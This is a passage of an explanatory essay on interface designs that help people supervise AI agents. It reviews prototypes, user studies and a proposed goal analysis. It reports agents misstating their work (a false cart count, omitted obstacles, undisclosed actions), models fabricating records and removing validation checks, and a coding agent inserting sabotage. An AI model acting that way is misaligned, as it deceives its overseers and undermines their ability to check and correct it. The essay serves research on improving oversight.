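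A large effect in a small sample can still be due to chance. The 95% interval for the effect on time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may save a lot of time or add a little. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface may make accuracy much worse or much better. If the true effect were 0.18, an experiment with two separate groups would need nearly 500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it does so barely (0.01 to 1.88) and is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. The time comparison is also limited because it covers only the errors that people caught, which may have differed between the interfaces.

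### The record and the agent's own account

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's reasoning, ticking each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't. Participants therefore saw the agent's claim repeated in a form that looked like an independent check.

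An agent's report is weaker evidence than a recorded fact because it is reliable only if the agent understood what happened and mentioned it. In the pizza case, a saved copy of the cart page would have shown two items whatever the agent believed or wrote in the log.

Agents also leave out things they know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced the two models in November 2026, reported that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Reporting can therefore get worse while most other measures hold steady.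 A user who had learned how far to trust the older model's reports would have trusted the new models' reports too much.

Other evidence suggests that models don't always report their actions accurately. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 partly because the model did not always accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These audits deliberately search for bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

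Information can also be lost unintentionally. In long sessions, models have summarised their earlier work to make room for more, and OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to state its assumptions and to write its final answer for someone who has not followed its progress. These should make the agent's account more useful, but supervisors would still be relying on the agent to describe its own work.

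A display should therefore mark which items the surrounding software recorded and which the agent wrote. For the cases above, with some invented details, it might show:

| Subject | Recorded by the software | Written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | The cart page lists two items | "Three items added" |
| Youth ticket | No page the agent opened gives a youth price | "Youth ticket: $22" |
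| Missing file | An attempt to open the file failed | No mention |

Showing the two side by side exposes the contradiction in the pizza order and the lack of support for the youth price. It also reveals the missing file, because the log records the failed attempt even if the agent never mentions it. A requirement should get a tick only if something in the record supports it.

Records have limits too. A screenshot may show a page that has not finished loading, as happened in some Magentic-UI runs, and the website itself may be wrong. A log that the agent can change is no longer a record. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's audits found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. A summary that a second model writes from the log is also an account rather than a record, even though the supervised agent did not write it.

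None of these experiments tested labels of this kind, which people may ignore. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Prototypes for long runs and several agents

Three other prototypes from 2026 address waiting for an agent, returning to a task and running several agents at once. Their designers tested all three with users but mostly measured speed, effort and engagement.

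*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) displays each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens views of the agent's run at different levels of detail, including a timeline and a list of actions. Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about finished runs, such as how long a step had taken or which files the agent had produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. The study tested whether they could find facts in a trace, which a supervisor needs to do, but not whether they could judge the quality of the agent's work.

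AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that turns the task into a list of criteria and checks them against the transcript and the files. In a separate test without users, agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. One audit by the manager raised a mid-sized model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, though the scoring program checked only that the files existed.

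Sidecar, a prototype by Pu and colleagues, is a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's run and lists decisions the agent made without being asked to, along with ideas the user might want to explore. Sixteen people tried it while making a web application or a video. They switched away less, felt more involved and noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. But their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the main task. Suggestions about the agent's current work were more helpful than those about much later steps.

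ParallelPilot, by Long and colleagues, is a dashboard for supervising several coding agents. Before work starts, it warns about tasks that would edit the same file. Each agent then has a card showing its status and a one-line summary, and the card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer. The user can open a longer summary or go to the agent's own window. In short sessions, 16 developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with ParallelPilot than without it and supervised about one more agent at peak. They also reported that keeping track took less effort.

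Participants' sense of control did not significantly improve, and they did not feel more successful at redirecting the agents. Long and colleagues conclude that a display can make parallel work easier to follow without making it easier to verify. This fits the results from Magentic-UI, where people found errors faster but didn't find more of them. A blinking card helps when an agent detects that it is stuck, but not when an agent has finished with a wrong answer and a green "completed" label.

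### Keeping supervisors able and willing

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays of the agent's activity will not be enough for oversight, because the way people build and use agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking results and foreseeing harm. The agent produces more than they can review, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming it will do what its plan says. Their careless approvals may become training data for the next agent.

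The paper extends to agents both the automation conundrum and Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they no longer practise. It is a position paper that draws on existing research, much of it about older automation or chatbots, and it doesn't measure how fast people's oversight of agents declines. Its practical advice still holds for designers. An interface should sometimes slow people down and make them think, and organisations should rotate supervisors and help them keep their skills.

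Supervisors' motivation matters as well. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with groups of three psychologists or computer scientists. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge.

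They then discussed what they needed, and in a second session they built paper models of a better interface. Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities
- insight into the AI's abilities and how it reaches decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other supervisors and with the AI

They combined these with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations. The workshops did not test whether the designs help people catch errors. Grading is also a batch of separate judgements rather than one long run. But a goal analysis would probably have found only the first two needs, since the others concern keeping a person attentive rather than what they need to know to make a decision.

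### What a goal-based analysis would ask

These projects learned what users need from interviews, workshops and trials of existing tools. None of them built on a published goal-directed task analysis of supervising language-model agents, if one exists. Parts of the interviews come close to such an analysis. For example, Long and colleagues asked developers what signalled that a session needed attention and how they judged its output. But the researchers organised the answers around supervisors' practices, such as planning and logging, and did not derive the information that each decision requires.

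An analyst could start with someone who hands research and purchases to several agents and returns later. The main goals might be to get results fit for their purpose, to prevent harm that nobody can undo, and to keep all the runs moving. Some of the decisions would be:

| Decision | Information requirements | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the agent's choices would I have made differently? | Each assumption, and how the result would change without it | The agent's list, plus a separate check for assumptions it left out |
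| Which parts of the result should I check myself? | Which figures came from a source, which are estimates, and what the agent failed to find | Saved pages and failed steps |
| What would happen if I allowed this action, compared with refusing it? | What the action will change, whether anyone can undo it, and what the agent will do after each answer | The exact command, not a description of it |
| Which run should I turn to first? | Which agents are waiting, since when, and what they will do without an answer | Session status and timestamps |

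The Magentic-UI trace contains much of this information, but lists it in the order of the agent's actions. The specification comes closer to the first two decisions. None of the prototypes' descriptions mentions showing what an agent will do if nobody answers. The dispatcher also needed to know this about the planner.

The analysis would still leave the designer with too many assumptions to show, and the value of information can help rank them. Suppose, using invented prices, that the aquarium passes cost $290 in total and that each visit without them requires two adult tickets at $35 each and a youth ticket at an estimated $22, while the two-year-old enters free. Four visits would then cost $368, so the passes save $78. If the youth ticket turns out to cost $18, the passes save $62, and the family should still buy them. But if the family lives in Washington and residents pay $24 per adult,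 the four visits cost $280 and the passes lose $10. The display should therefore put the assumption about residency first and show the youth price further down, marked as an estimate.
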